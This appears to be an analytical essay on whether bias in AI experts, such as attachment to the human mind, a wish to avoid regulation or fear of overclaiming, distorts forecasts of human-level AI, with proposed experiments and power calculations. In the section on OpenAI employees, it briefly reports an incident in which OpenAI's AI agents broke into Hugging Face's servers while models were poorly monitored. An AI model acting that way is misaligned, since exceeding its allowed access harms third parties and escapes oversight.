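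Researchers can still disagree about what a test shows. In 2023 one team reported that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Mitchell and a colleague found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original team replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models at the time did badly without a tool. An experimenter can find out which side is right by giving the models a counting tool, without asking about anyone's motives.

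Mathematicians have had good reasons to be wary of AI proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in May and June 2026, and 30 mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions. The referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems, and were impressed by one proof that took a different approach from the human solution. But they repeatedly found solutions that treated the routine steps in meticulous detail and skipped over the hardest ones, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed results.

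Abouzaid had found the answers in an earlier round hard to check because the mistakes were so unlike human ones. "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" he told Scientific American for *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Fluent technical language is normally a sign that the writer understands the subject. A referee who can't rely on that sign has reason to trust an AI proof less until someone has checked it. That reason disappears once a proof checker such as Lean has verified the proof, as happened with the two Millennium Prize proofs in autumn 2026.

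Someone might also prefer human proofs because they teach readers more, even while expecting AI to prove almost anything. The mathematician Terence Tao (2025) argued in an online discussion among Lean users that people who look for a proof try different strategies, compare earlier work and learn from failed attempts. Some of what they learn affects how they present the result. A machine's proof could therefore be correct but teach readers less.

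Mathematicians' reactions in autumn 2026 also provide little evidence about pride. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) cites a report in Nature, headlined "Mathematicians Are up in Arms", about the 700 mathematics preprints that OpenAI posted online. People can accept the results and still be angry about who will have to check so many papers or who gets the credit. The same paper cites an article arguing that a Lean check does not guarantee that the accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. That objection is specific to the written proof and doesn't dispute the verified theorem.

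### The nearest studies of scientists

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which experts grade identical proofs or research ideas with human and AI labels assigned at random. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the AI solutions animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, but this hid only which AI system wrote each one. Referees marked the human solutions in a separate round, so we can't compare the two sets of marks.

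Two studies of research abstracts found little sign of a penalty for AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors, some with PhD-level training, edited abstracts written by people or by AI, and reviewers then judged the results. Telling the authors that an abstract came from AI had only minor effects on how they treated it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who were told that AI had helped to write an abstract trusted it more. Readers who weren't told sometimes suspected AI even when a person had written the whole abstract, and such suspicion can lower people's opinion of a text. But abstracts are a poor test of attachment to the human mind, because few scientists would feel diminished by a machine that can summarise a paper.

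*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) used a more suitable design, but its reviewers were AI systems. The researchers changed only the statement on each paper about how its authors had used AI. The reviewers didn't penalise papers for AI assistance. Some penalised a statement that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them penalised a statement that AI had done all the work. If human experts responded the same way, the reason might be attachment to the human mind or a reasonable belief that unsupervised AI makes more mistakes.

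### The missing experiment

Experimenters could ask mathematicians to referee correct, unpublished proofs, all rewritten in the same style so that the wording doesn't reveal who found them. They would tell a random half of the referees that a person had found a proof, and the other half that an AI had. Each referee would mark correctness, originality and depth separately. Later the experimenters would announce that Lean had verified the proof and ask for the marks again. They would have to explain the deception to the referees at the end.

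The stated time should vary too. In both the group told that the author was a person and the group told it was a machine, some referees would hear that the proof took three years and others that it took an afternoon. The separate marks and times would help to distinguish three reasons for marking down AI proofs.

| Reason for lower marks | Correctness | Originality and depth after the Lean check | Effect of a short search |
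|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of subtle errors | Lower for AI until the Lean check | Same for both labels | None |
| Respect for effort | Same for both labels | Same for both labels if the time is the same | Lower marks for people and AI alike |
| Attachment to the human mind | Little difference, because correctness is hard to dispute | Lower for AI even if the time is the same | Little or none |

Some other proofs should contain a planted mistake. If referees who think a proof comes from AI catch more of these mistakes without rejecting more of the correct proofs, their suspicion makes them better judges, but if they only reject more correct proofs, it makes them worse.

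Mathematicians aren't necessarily AI experts, so researchers would also need to test people who do AI research. They could use proposals for AI experiments instead of proofs, then run some of the experiments to see which marks were most accurate. They should also ask each expert for a timeline, because an expert who marks down machine-made work may still expect HLMI soon. A penalty would be evidence about timelines only if the experts who showed it most strongly also gave later dates than equally well-informed colleagues.

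The test would need many referees. Suppose they would accept about half the proofs, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* in the acceptance rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Then, approximately:

reports needed in each group = 4 ÷ *d*²

A test would need about 213 reports in each group (4 ÷ 0.137²) to detect a difference as large as the 13.7 points in the study of literary texts. Abouzaid and colleagues collected at least two reports on each of 39 solutions, so at least 78 in all. Two groups of 39 reports could reliably reveal only differences of about 32 points or more. In practice, both groups would have to be larger than these calculations suggest, because reports on the same proof or by the same referee aren't fully independent.

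### Strengthening people's self-worth first

Even a penalty that remained after the Lean check might reflect an honest belief that AI only recombines known ideas. To separate this belief from attachment, researchers could use self-affirmation exercises, which are meant to make people feel secure about their own worth. Baum, quoted by Yampolskiy, suggests that people accept threatening information more readily when they feel this way.

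Before refereeing, half the participants could spend ten minutes writing about something that matters a great deal to them, such as a friendship. The others would write about something that matters to other people but not to them. The subject should be unrelated to mathematics or AI, so that the exercise teaches participants nothing about machines. It would then give a referee who honestly thinks AI is unoriginal no reason to change her mind.

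The table gives invented average marks for originality, out of ten.

| Writing exercise | Proof labelled human | Proof labelled AI | Penalty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-affirming | 7.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

In this example, the exercise removes 0.6 points of the penalty, and the researchers could attribute that reduction to threatened self-worth. The remaining 0.4 points might come from an honest belief, or from attachment that the exercise was too weak to remove. If the exercise had only made people more generous, the marks for both labels would have risen equally and the penalty would still be 1.0. Detecting a change in the penalty takes about four times as many reports as detecting a penalty of the same size, or about 1,700 reports for a change of 13.7 points in the acceptance rate.

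Self-affirmation could also lower the marks some people give. An AI researcher whose self-respect depends on the success of AI might overrate a machine's proof, then give it a lower mark once she felt secure. If as many participants lowered their marks as raised them, the average penalty would stay the same and hide both biases. The researchers should therefore ask participants beforehand how much they value human uniqueness and how much pride they take in AI's progress, and predict whether each group's marks will rise or fall.

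Researchers could use the same exercise to test whether attachment affects timelines. If experts who wrote about a friendship gave a median date for HLMI five years earlier than experts who did the neutral exercise, attachment was probably making their forecasts later. If they gave AI proofs higher marks but the same dates for HLMI, attachment would seem to affect how they judge a machine's work but not when they expect HLMI.

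## Testing for a wish to avoid regulation

Researchers can test whether people bias their forecasts to avoid regulation by comparing people who have different amounts to lose from it, or by following the same people before and after a law becomes likely. Writing about a friendship is unlikely to change the forecast of someone who fears a licensing law, because the law would still cost them just as much. The comparisons so far show little difference between company staff and academics. But most of them concern what AI will be able to do, whereas a wish to avoid regulation should mainly affect what people say about AI's dangers.

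### The tobacco precedent

In December 1953 executives of several US cigarette companies met because scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. As long as the science seemed unsettled, politicians had an excuse to wait.

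In a 2018 paper, Seth Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. One statement can serve both purposes. Tobacco companies aimed their scepticism at officials and the public rather than scientists, and other industries later copied them on acid rain and global warming. Baum asked whether AI companies might do the same with superintelligence.

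Baum reasoned that companies usually do this only when a risky product makes money and regulation could stop it. Several of the world's largest corporations were already working on AGI and could afford a campaign as big as the tobacco industry's. They wouldn't have to invent doubts, because many computer scientists sincerely thought superintelligence was far off or impossible. The doubts would also be hard to dispel, because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist, whereas climate scientists can rely on well-understood physics. Finally, the people who know most about AI are those who build it, which Baum compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

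He then looked for signs of this and found few. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and they seldom attacked the scholars who were worried. Of 45 AGI projects in a survey he cited, only two dismissed concerns about the technology's risks. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, says that some technology companies showed hints of politicised scepticism, "but not to any significant extent".

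A project's owner may tell lawmakers things that don't reflect its researchers' attitudes. Baum gave the example of ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. An AI company, its employees and academics in the same field may have different interests, so evidence about one of them is not evidence about the others.

Even a successful campaign might not change timelines. Baum expected companies to concentrate on denying that superintelligence would be dangerous. They could also claim that their own designs were safe and their rivals' were not. They would be pushing timelines later only if they denied that superintelligence was possible.

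Yampolskiy thinks that, even without a campaign, AI researchers whose careers depend on unobstructed development will find it hard to accept that their work is unsafe. In his view, they fear that one concession will lead to extra safety work that slows them down, then to a moratorium like the one on human cloning, or even a ban. He says that any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest. He is probably right, but a panel can flag a conflict without showing that it has changed anyone's judgement.

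He does offer one piece of direct evidence. Some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI, because they worried it might harm the development and funding of AI research. We can't tell whether they thought the paper was wrong or only that it was bad publicity.

### What has changed since 2018

Baum wrote that it was unclear how profitable AGI would be. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together now have tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to protect.

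Regulation has also become a real possibility. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In October 2026 twenty House Democrats called for independent oversight of OpenAI's most capable models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

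Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China.

The tobacco companies said the danger was unproven, whereas the fund's argument depends on AI being powerful enough to matter in a contest between countries. A lobbyist who says that America must beat China to advanced AI can't easily add that advanced AI is decades away. AlgorithmWatch also sees a contrast with tobacco. When Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive systems, their experts said the evidence was too weak, but AI executives have emphasised existential risk, which AlgorithmWatch also regards as a strategy.

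Baum's conditions now hold, and some of the industry is campaigning against regulation, but not mainly by claiming that AI is weak or far away. A wish to avoid regulation is therefore a poor explanation for forecasts that AI will arrive late, though it could still explain low estimates of danger.

### Do AI experts oppose regulation?

The suspicion assumes that AI experts want to avoid regulation of their field. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, surveyed experts and the US public for the Pew Research Center. Both groups were more often worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than too much. This was true of the experts even though they had more reason to fear a law that slowed AI down, since 76 per cent of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

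Pew ran its survey in the summer and autumn of 2024, before the change of US administration, and opinion may have shifted since. Fifty-three per cent of the experts also had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. An expert who wants regulation might therefore still hope that a particular bill fails, because they expect it to be a bad law.

Experts' trust in companies varied with where they worked. Sixty per cent of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Company staff may be protecting their employers, or they may know about precautions that outsiders can't see. People who distrust AI companies may also choose not to work for them. But the two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate. If company staff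 were looking for reasons to avoid regulation, we'd expect them to rate that ability lower than academics did.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems that can feel or perceive. Sixty-six per cent of the public thought governments should regulate such systems now, while 41 per cent of the AI researchers were in favour and 40 per cent against. This difference seems at first to support the suspicion that a wish to avoid regulation biases experts' forecasts.

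But the AI researchers and the public seem to have disagreed only about timing. Seventy-eight per cent of the researchers and 70 per cent of the public rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. Sixty-eight per cent of the researchers said that developers should start putting safeguards in place immediately. The median researcher saw only a 1 per cent chance that any existing system had subjective experience, and someone who thinks a technology doesn't exist yet has an honest reason to think that regulating it can wait.

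The survey also collected timelines, so it provides a rough test of the suspicion. If being unenthusiastic about regulation leads people to forecast later dates for the technology, the AI researchers should have given later dates than the public. But both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which such systems would be 50 per cent likely to exist. The median AI researcher also gave a 10 per cent chance that such systems would never exist, compared with 25 per cent for the median member of the public.

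This test could miss a real bias, because AI researchers know more about AI than the public does. Their knowledge might lead them to expect these systems in 2040, and a dislike of regulation might then push their forecast back to 2050. A better test would compare AI researchers who favour early regulation with equally knowledgeable colleagues who oppose it.

### Forecasts by profession

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compared four groups with different interests: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. If industry staff played down AI to protect their income, we would expect them to forecast less progress than the other groups.

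The researchers compared each pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent, showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20 at their threshold. Because the same people answered all the questions, significant results tend to cluster, so the excess is less notable than it would be if the comparisons were independent. The researchers concluded that the professions have much the same expectations of the future. This is evidence against the idea that a wish to avoid regulation biases forecasts, and equally against the popular idea that company staff exaggerate.

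Karger and colleagues found similar agreement in a survey that included employees of AI companies, policy researchers and academic economists, who mostly have no AI product to defend or sell. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US economic growth of 2.5 per cent, somewhat above the usual official forecasts.

LEAP's groups were too small to reveal a modest bias, as its researchers acknowledge. For two groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ members, the smallest difference that a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is approximately:

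2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations

Suppose the forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 76 people in each group, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. If industry staff forecast 5 points lower than computer scientists, the test would usually miss it. Only 20 of the industry panellists worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). A test comparing those 20 with the computer scientists could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

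Even a bigger panel wouldn't reveal a bias that all four professions shared, or opposite motives that cancelled out among industry staff. Profession is also a poor measure of what someone could lose from regulation. An economist may own shares in Nvidia, an academic may depend on a company grant, and a company engineer may work on a product that no bill would affect.

Few questions in LEAP's first three surveys are about outcomes that would frighten legislators, so the panel's agreement on how many working hours AI will assist in 2030 is weak evidence of how its members would answer a question about catastrophe.

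Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Most of LEAP's panel expected much slower progress. A strict law could cost these company leaders more than anyone, so if a wish to avoid regulation affected timelines, we would expect them to give later dates than other experts, but they give some of the earliest.

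They may have better information, or they may be trying to attract investors. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to start AI companies. Whatever the reason, their early dates don't show that they are candid about danger.

### How much sponsorship matters in medicine

Medical research gives some idea of how far money can bias expert conclusions. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. It covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 other studies reached favourable conclusions, we would expect about 80 out of 100 sponsored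 ones to do so.

The usual measures of a study's quality didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias arose when researchers interpreted their data. AI experts could similarly agree on a benchmark score but disagree about what it means.

The 34 per cent doesn't carry over to AI forecasts. The bias might be smaller, because someone who answers a survey can't pick a weak rival treatment for comparison or leave an unwelcome trial unpublished, as a drug company can. It might also be larger, because a trial produces data that limit what researchers can plausibly conclude, and someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe in 2040 has far less data.

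The direction of the bias is easier to transfer from medicine to AI. A sponsor wants its product to look effective and safe, which for an AI company would mean high forecasts of ability and low estimates of danger. The medical evidence is therefore a reason to suspect that company staff understate risk, but also that they forecast timelines that are too early rather than too late.

### A before-and-after test

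Comparisons between groups can't separate the effect of a financial stake from the effects of other differences between the groups. Following the same people's forecasts while a bill is pending would isolate it better, but no published study seems to have done this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey shows that repeating a question is practical. But the institute waited nine months before it asked about AI's importance again, and by then so much had happened in AI that nobody could attribute a change in the answers to one law. A test of regulation avoidance should leave only a few weeks between the two sets of answers.

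Suppose a panel of 200 people makes two forecasts every month. The first is the chance that an AI system will cause at least 1,000 deaths by 2032. The second is the chance that a model will score 90 per cent on a certain coding test by the end of next year. The second forecast serves as a control because that score wouldn't alarm legislators. Half of the panellists own shares in leading AI companies, and the other half have no financial connection with them. Then a senator introduces a bill that would require those companies to get a licence for each new model.

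The risk question should tell panellists to assume that no new law passes. Otherwise they might lower their estimates because they expect a new law to reduce the risk.

These are invented averages for the month before the bill and the month after:

| Group | Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 1,000 deaths | 12% | 8% | −4 |
| Shareholders | Coding test | 60% | 61% | +1 |
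| No stake | 1,000 deaths | 14% | 13% | −1 |
| No stake | Coding test | 58% | 59% | +1 |

The shareholders' risk estimates fell by 4 points, but some of that might be due to news. If a reassuring safety study came out that month, people without shares should have responded to it too, and their estimates fell by 1 point. The difference is:

risk: (8 − 12) − (13 − 14) = −3 points

The shareholders might also have heard that a new model was disappointing, which would be an honest reason to expect less harm from AI. In that case they should have become less optimistic about the coding test as well:

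coding test: (61 − 60) − (59 − 58) = 0 points

They didn't, so the remaining 3 points fit a wish to avoid regulation. If both differences had been −3, bad news about the model would have been the better explanation.

Chance could still produce a 3-point difference. Suppose we subtract each person's change on the coding question from their change on the risk question, and the results have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then 12 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 1.7 points, and chance alone would produce a difference of at least 3 points about 8 times in 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point effect, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, but LEAP has 76 from industry.

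The researchers should keep surveying the shareholders after the bill passes or fails. If it fails and their average estimate goes back up to 12 per cent, regulation avoidance becomes a much more likely explanation for the drop, because anything they had learned about AI in the meantime would still be true. Shareholders may also hear about the bill before its sponsor introduces it. Their estimates could then start to fall early, and the drop measured after the bill's introduction would be smaller than the full drop.

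To check whether the shareholders are hiding what they believe, the researchers could tell a random half of each group that the Senate committee will see their names and answers, and keep the other half anonymous. If forecasts drop equally among the named and anonymous shareholders, that would suggest that the shareholders had convinced themselves of the lower forecasts, or that the bill had prompted them to think harder about the risk.

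A third group, academics who own no shares but whose experiments would need a licence, would help to separate financial motives from a general dislike of rules. If their estimates fell as much as the shareholders' did, money would not be the main cause.

Companies can't join a panel, but researchers can compare what a company tells legislators about a risk with what it tells investors. US securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about serious risks, so if a company disclosed a danger to investors but left it out of its evidence to a committee, that would be a warning sign that it wanted to avoid regulation. The comparison has to cover the same risk over the same period, since a company's prospectus lists many remote risks that nobody would expect it to mention in a short hearing.

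### Why employees' public words are weak evidence

Company staff may have reasons to stay quiet whatever they believe about AI, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 has probably given them another. Their public statements may therefore be a poor guide to their beliefs, though checking them would be quicker.

OpenAI fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was auditing the incident at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) sets out both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

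OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disputed this in a four-page letter and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term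 interests.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later gave more detail, reporting that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin writes that the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

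Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but either one gives OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be careful. If the researchers are right, people who work closely with outside safety groups risk losing their jobs. Employees who talk to outside experts still have to worry about saying something they shouldn't, even if OpenAI is right. The three wrote in their letter that firings like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at the company.

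Employees' silence is hard to interpret because outsiders can't tell from the number of public warnings whether most employees are worried. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees think its models are dangerous, and one in ten of them says so publicly. Outsiders hear 30 warnings. They would also hear 30 if 600 employees thought so but only one in twenty of them spoke publicly.

This problem predates the dispute. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Employees can use a hotline to raise a concern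 with the company, but outsiders can't learn from it how many employees share that concern. Miles Brundage, a senior adviser, gave restrictions on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

Some worries do stay inside AI companies. The House Democrats' letter, as Constantin describes it, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Citing The New York Times, the letter says the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the executives were worried about a release date, and a wish to avoid regulation isn't needed to explain their reply.

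Confidentiality can also make an employee's public timeline later than their private one. Suppose an engineer has watched an unreleased model do a month of her work in a day and now expects HLMI by 2030. She can't mention the model, so she tells a conference audience 2035, a date she can defend with published results. The five-year gap would look like an attempt to avoid regulation, although she is only keeping a trade secret.

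An anonymous survey would provide better evidence, but only if staff trusted it. Staff who have read that their employer may check personal phones might not answer frankly on any device, so the organisers would have to collect as little identifying information as possible and explain who could see the answers.

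## Testing for fear of overclaiming

Experts who fear overclaiming should give bolder forecasts anonymously, because anonymity would protect them from ridicule as well as from their employers. No published study seems to have compared signed and anonymous AI timelines. Most of the evidence comes from what researchers say about one another, and from a similar dispute about climate scientists.

### Funding collapses and the field's reputation

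In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) judged that AI had achieved far less than its researchers had promised, and the council sharply cut its support. Funding and interest fell again in the late 1980s after another boom, and most people use "AI winter" to mean this second collapse.

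AI might have lost its British funding even if researchers had promised less. *What is science for?*, a historical study of the affair, traces Lighthill's criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, and finds that the council gave him a preliminary steer. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. Many researchers still concluded that a field which promises too much will lose its money, and that belief could make them afraid of overclaiming even if overclaiming didn't cause the collapse.

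Few of today's AI experts lost funding in either collapse. Someone who started a doctorate at 22 would now be 75 if they started in 1973, and 61 if they started in 1987. If the fear of overclaiming is common, most of those who feel it must have learned it from older colleagues. Comparing veterans with newcomers might then not reveal the fear, because both groups would be equally cautious.

Seth Baum suggested in a 2018 paper that some academics play down superintelligence to protect the AI field's reputation and funding. His example was Peter Bentley, a computer scientist who derided beliefs about superintelligence and urged readers to marvel at the skill of the people who build AI. This is weak evidence, because Bentley could both admire his colleagues and sincerely find superintelligence absurd.

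Baum expected companies mainly to deny that superintelligence would be dangerous, and academics who worried about their reputation to deny that it was possible. Fear of overclaiming would therefore affect timelines more directly than a wish to avoid regulation would. Baum also thought this fear was weaker during a boom, when AI researchers can easily find jobs and don't have to defend the field's value. The boom has grown much larger since he wrote, so by his reasoning the fear should have faded, except perhaps among people who expect a crash.

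In *Facing ai extinction*, an April 2023 comment for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger also blamed the field's history. He had once assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about human extinction. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. By 2012 several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant.

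Krueger's explanation doesn't depend on fear. A researcher who has stopped thinking about human-level AI has no private forecast to hide, and would probably give much the same answer in an anonymous survey as in public. Spending a few hours on the question might change that researcher's mind, but it wouldn't change the answer of someone who was concealing a considered opinion.

### What researchers said in interviews

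Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether AI would automate AI research, and whether this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors without human help.

The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops at two leading AI conferences, and ten through professional contacts or by asking earlier participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven worked at frontier companies, meaning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one. Nine were at universities, including five PhD students. The other five worked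 elsewhere in industry or at nonprofit organisations.

Most of the frontier company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce ideas that change a field, because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. But the same student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

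Frontier company researchers also discussed the subject more freely than academics did. All of them said that they and their colleagues regularly talked about AI improving itself, and one praised company leaders for encouraging it. University researchers might find the subject awkward. A company researcher described the academic attitude as "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something". A PhD student said that anyone who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

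These remarks are the most direct evidence that fear of overclaiming exists. The one about funding is weaker, because it is an outsider's impression of universities and the speaker sounded unsure of the details. The PhD student was describing their own surroundings. Neither speaker said they had given a forecast they didn't believe.

One professor said that scepticism was part of academic culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." But the same professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Of the 25 participants, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did. Academics were evidently willing to make dramatic claims to an interviewer who promised them anonymity. They were still more sceptical than the company researchers, although anonymity should have reduced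 their fear of ridicule. Either much of their scepticism was sincere or they didn't feel anonymous in a recorded video call.

Field and colleagues record other explanations for the split. One researcher who had left a frontier company thought much of it came from first-hand experience. People inside the companies remembered how weak the models had been two and four years earlier, and had seen arguments against further progress turn out to be wrong. Others mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies, so people who are already optimistic choose to work there. More sceptical participants said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors instead of reviewers.

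We could try to separate these explanations by following researchers who move from a university to a company. Suppose a researcher publicly forecasts HLMI for 2045 before the move and 2032 after it. If her anonymous forecast was already 2032 before she moved, she may have been hiding it from her academic colleagues. If both forecasts changed after she saw the company's unreleased models, the evidence probably persuaded her. If her anonymous forecast stayed at 2045, she may be repeating what investors like to hear. If most researchers who move gave early dates both publicly and anonymously beforehand, the companies are hiring people who already expected HLMI soon.

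Four interviewees had moved the other way, out of frontier companies. They had mixed views about how clear the path was. Four people are too few to show whether leaving a company makes someone more sceptical or whether sceptics are more likely to leave.

A professor from China said that people there considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared mostly about applications that make money. If that is right, companies can be as sceptical as universities, so worries about research grants can't fully explain this scepticism.

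The sample is a serious limitation. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues didn't choose them at random and don't claim that they represent the whole field. The formula used earlier for LEAP's professions shows that a comparison of seven company researchers with nine academics could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and nobody measured whether a second person would have developed the same ones. The AI model Claude sorted participants into the positions that the paper's charts show.

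### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", meaning that they demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Climate sceptics often allege the opposite bias, accusing scientists of exaggerating to attract money and attention.

They compared measurements with earlier projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. None of the projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. But most temperature projections were about right.

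Brysse and colleagues also describe what happened to scientists who raised a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A hole opened over the Arctic in 2011.

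The closest thing to evidence of a public-private gap is a remark by Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. He told Brysse in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". He thought they were protecting their credibility.

A report with many authors can be more cautious than most of them even if nobody hides a belief. Suppose ten authors each expect a different rise in sea level, from 40 to 90 centimetres, and the report may state only a minimum rise that they all accept. That minimum will be 40 centimetres, even though nine of them expect more. Brysse and colleagues also suspect that groups err towards undramatic conclusions more than individuals do.

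Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to scientific values such as restraint and detachment, which make a dramatic claim feel unscientific. They don't think fear is the main cause. IPCC authors come from many countries, including some where climate scientists faced little hostility. Geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had a stake in the answer. An AI expert who valued restraint and detachment would demand just as much evidence for an early date in private as in public, so an anonymous survey wouldn't remove the bias.

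Pielke (2013), whose own comparison of projections with outcomes Brysse and colleagues had cited, rejected their conclusion in a blog post, *Science is the Shortcut*. He counted 11 cases in their paper. By his reading, scientists had been accurate in five, had overestimated the change in one and had underestimated it in five. If misses in either direction are equally likely, at least five out of six will be underestimates about 11 per cent of the time:

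(6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.11

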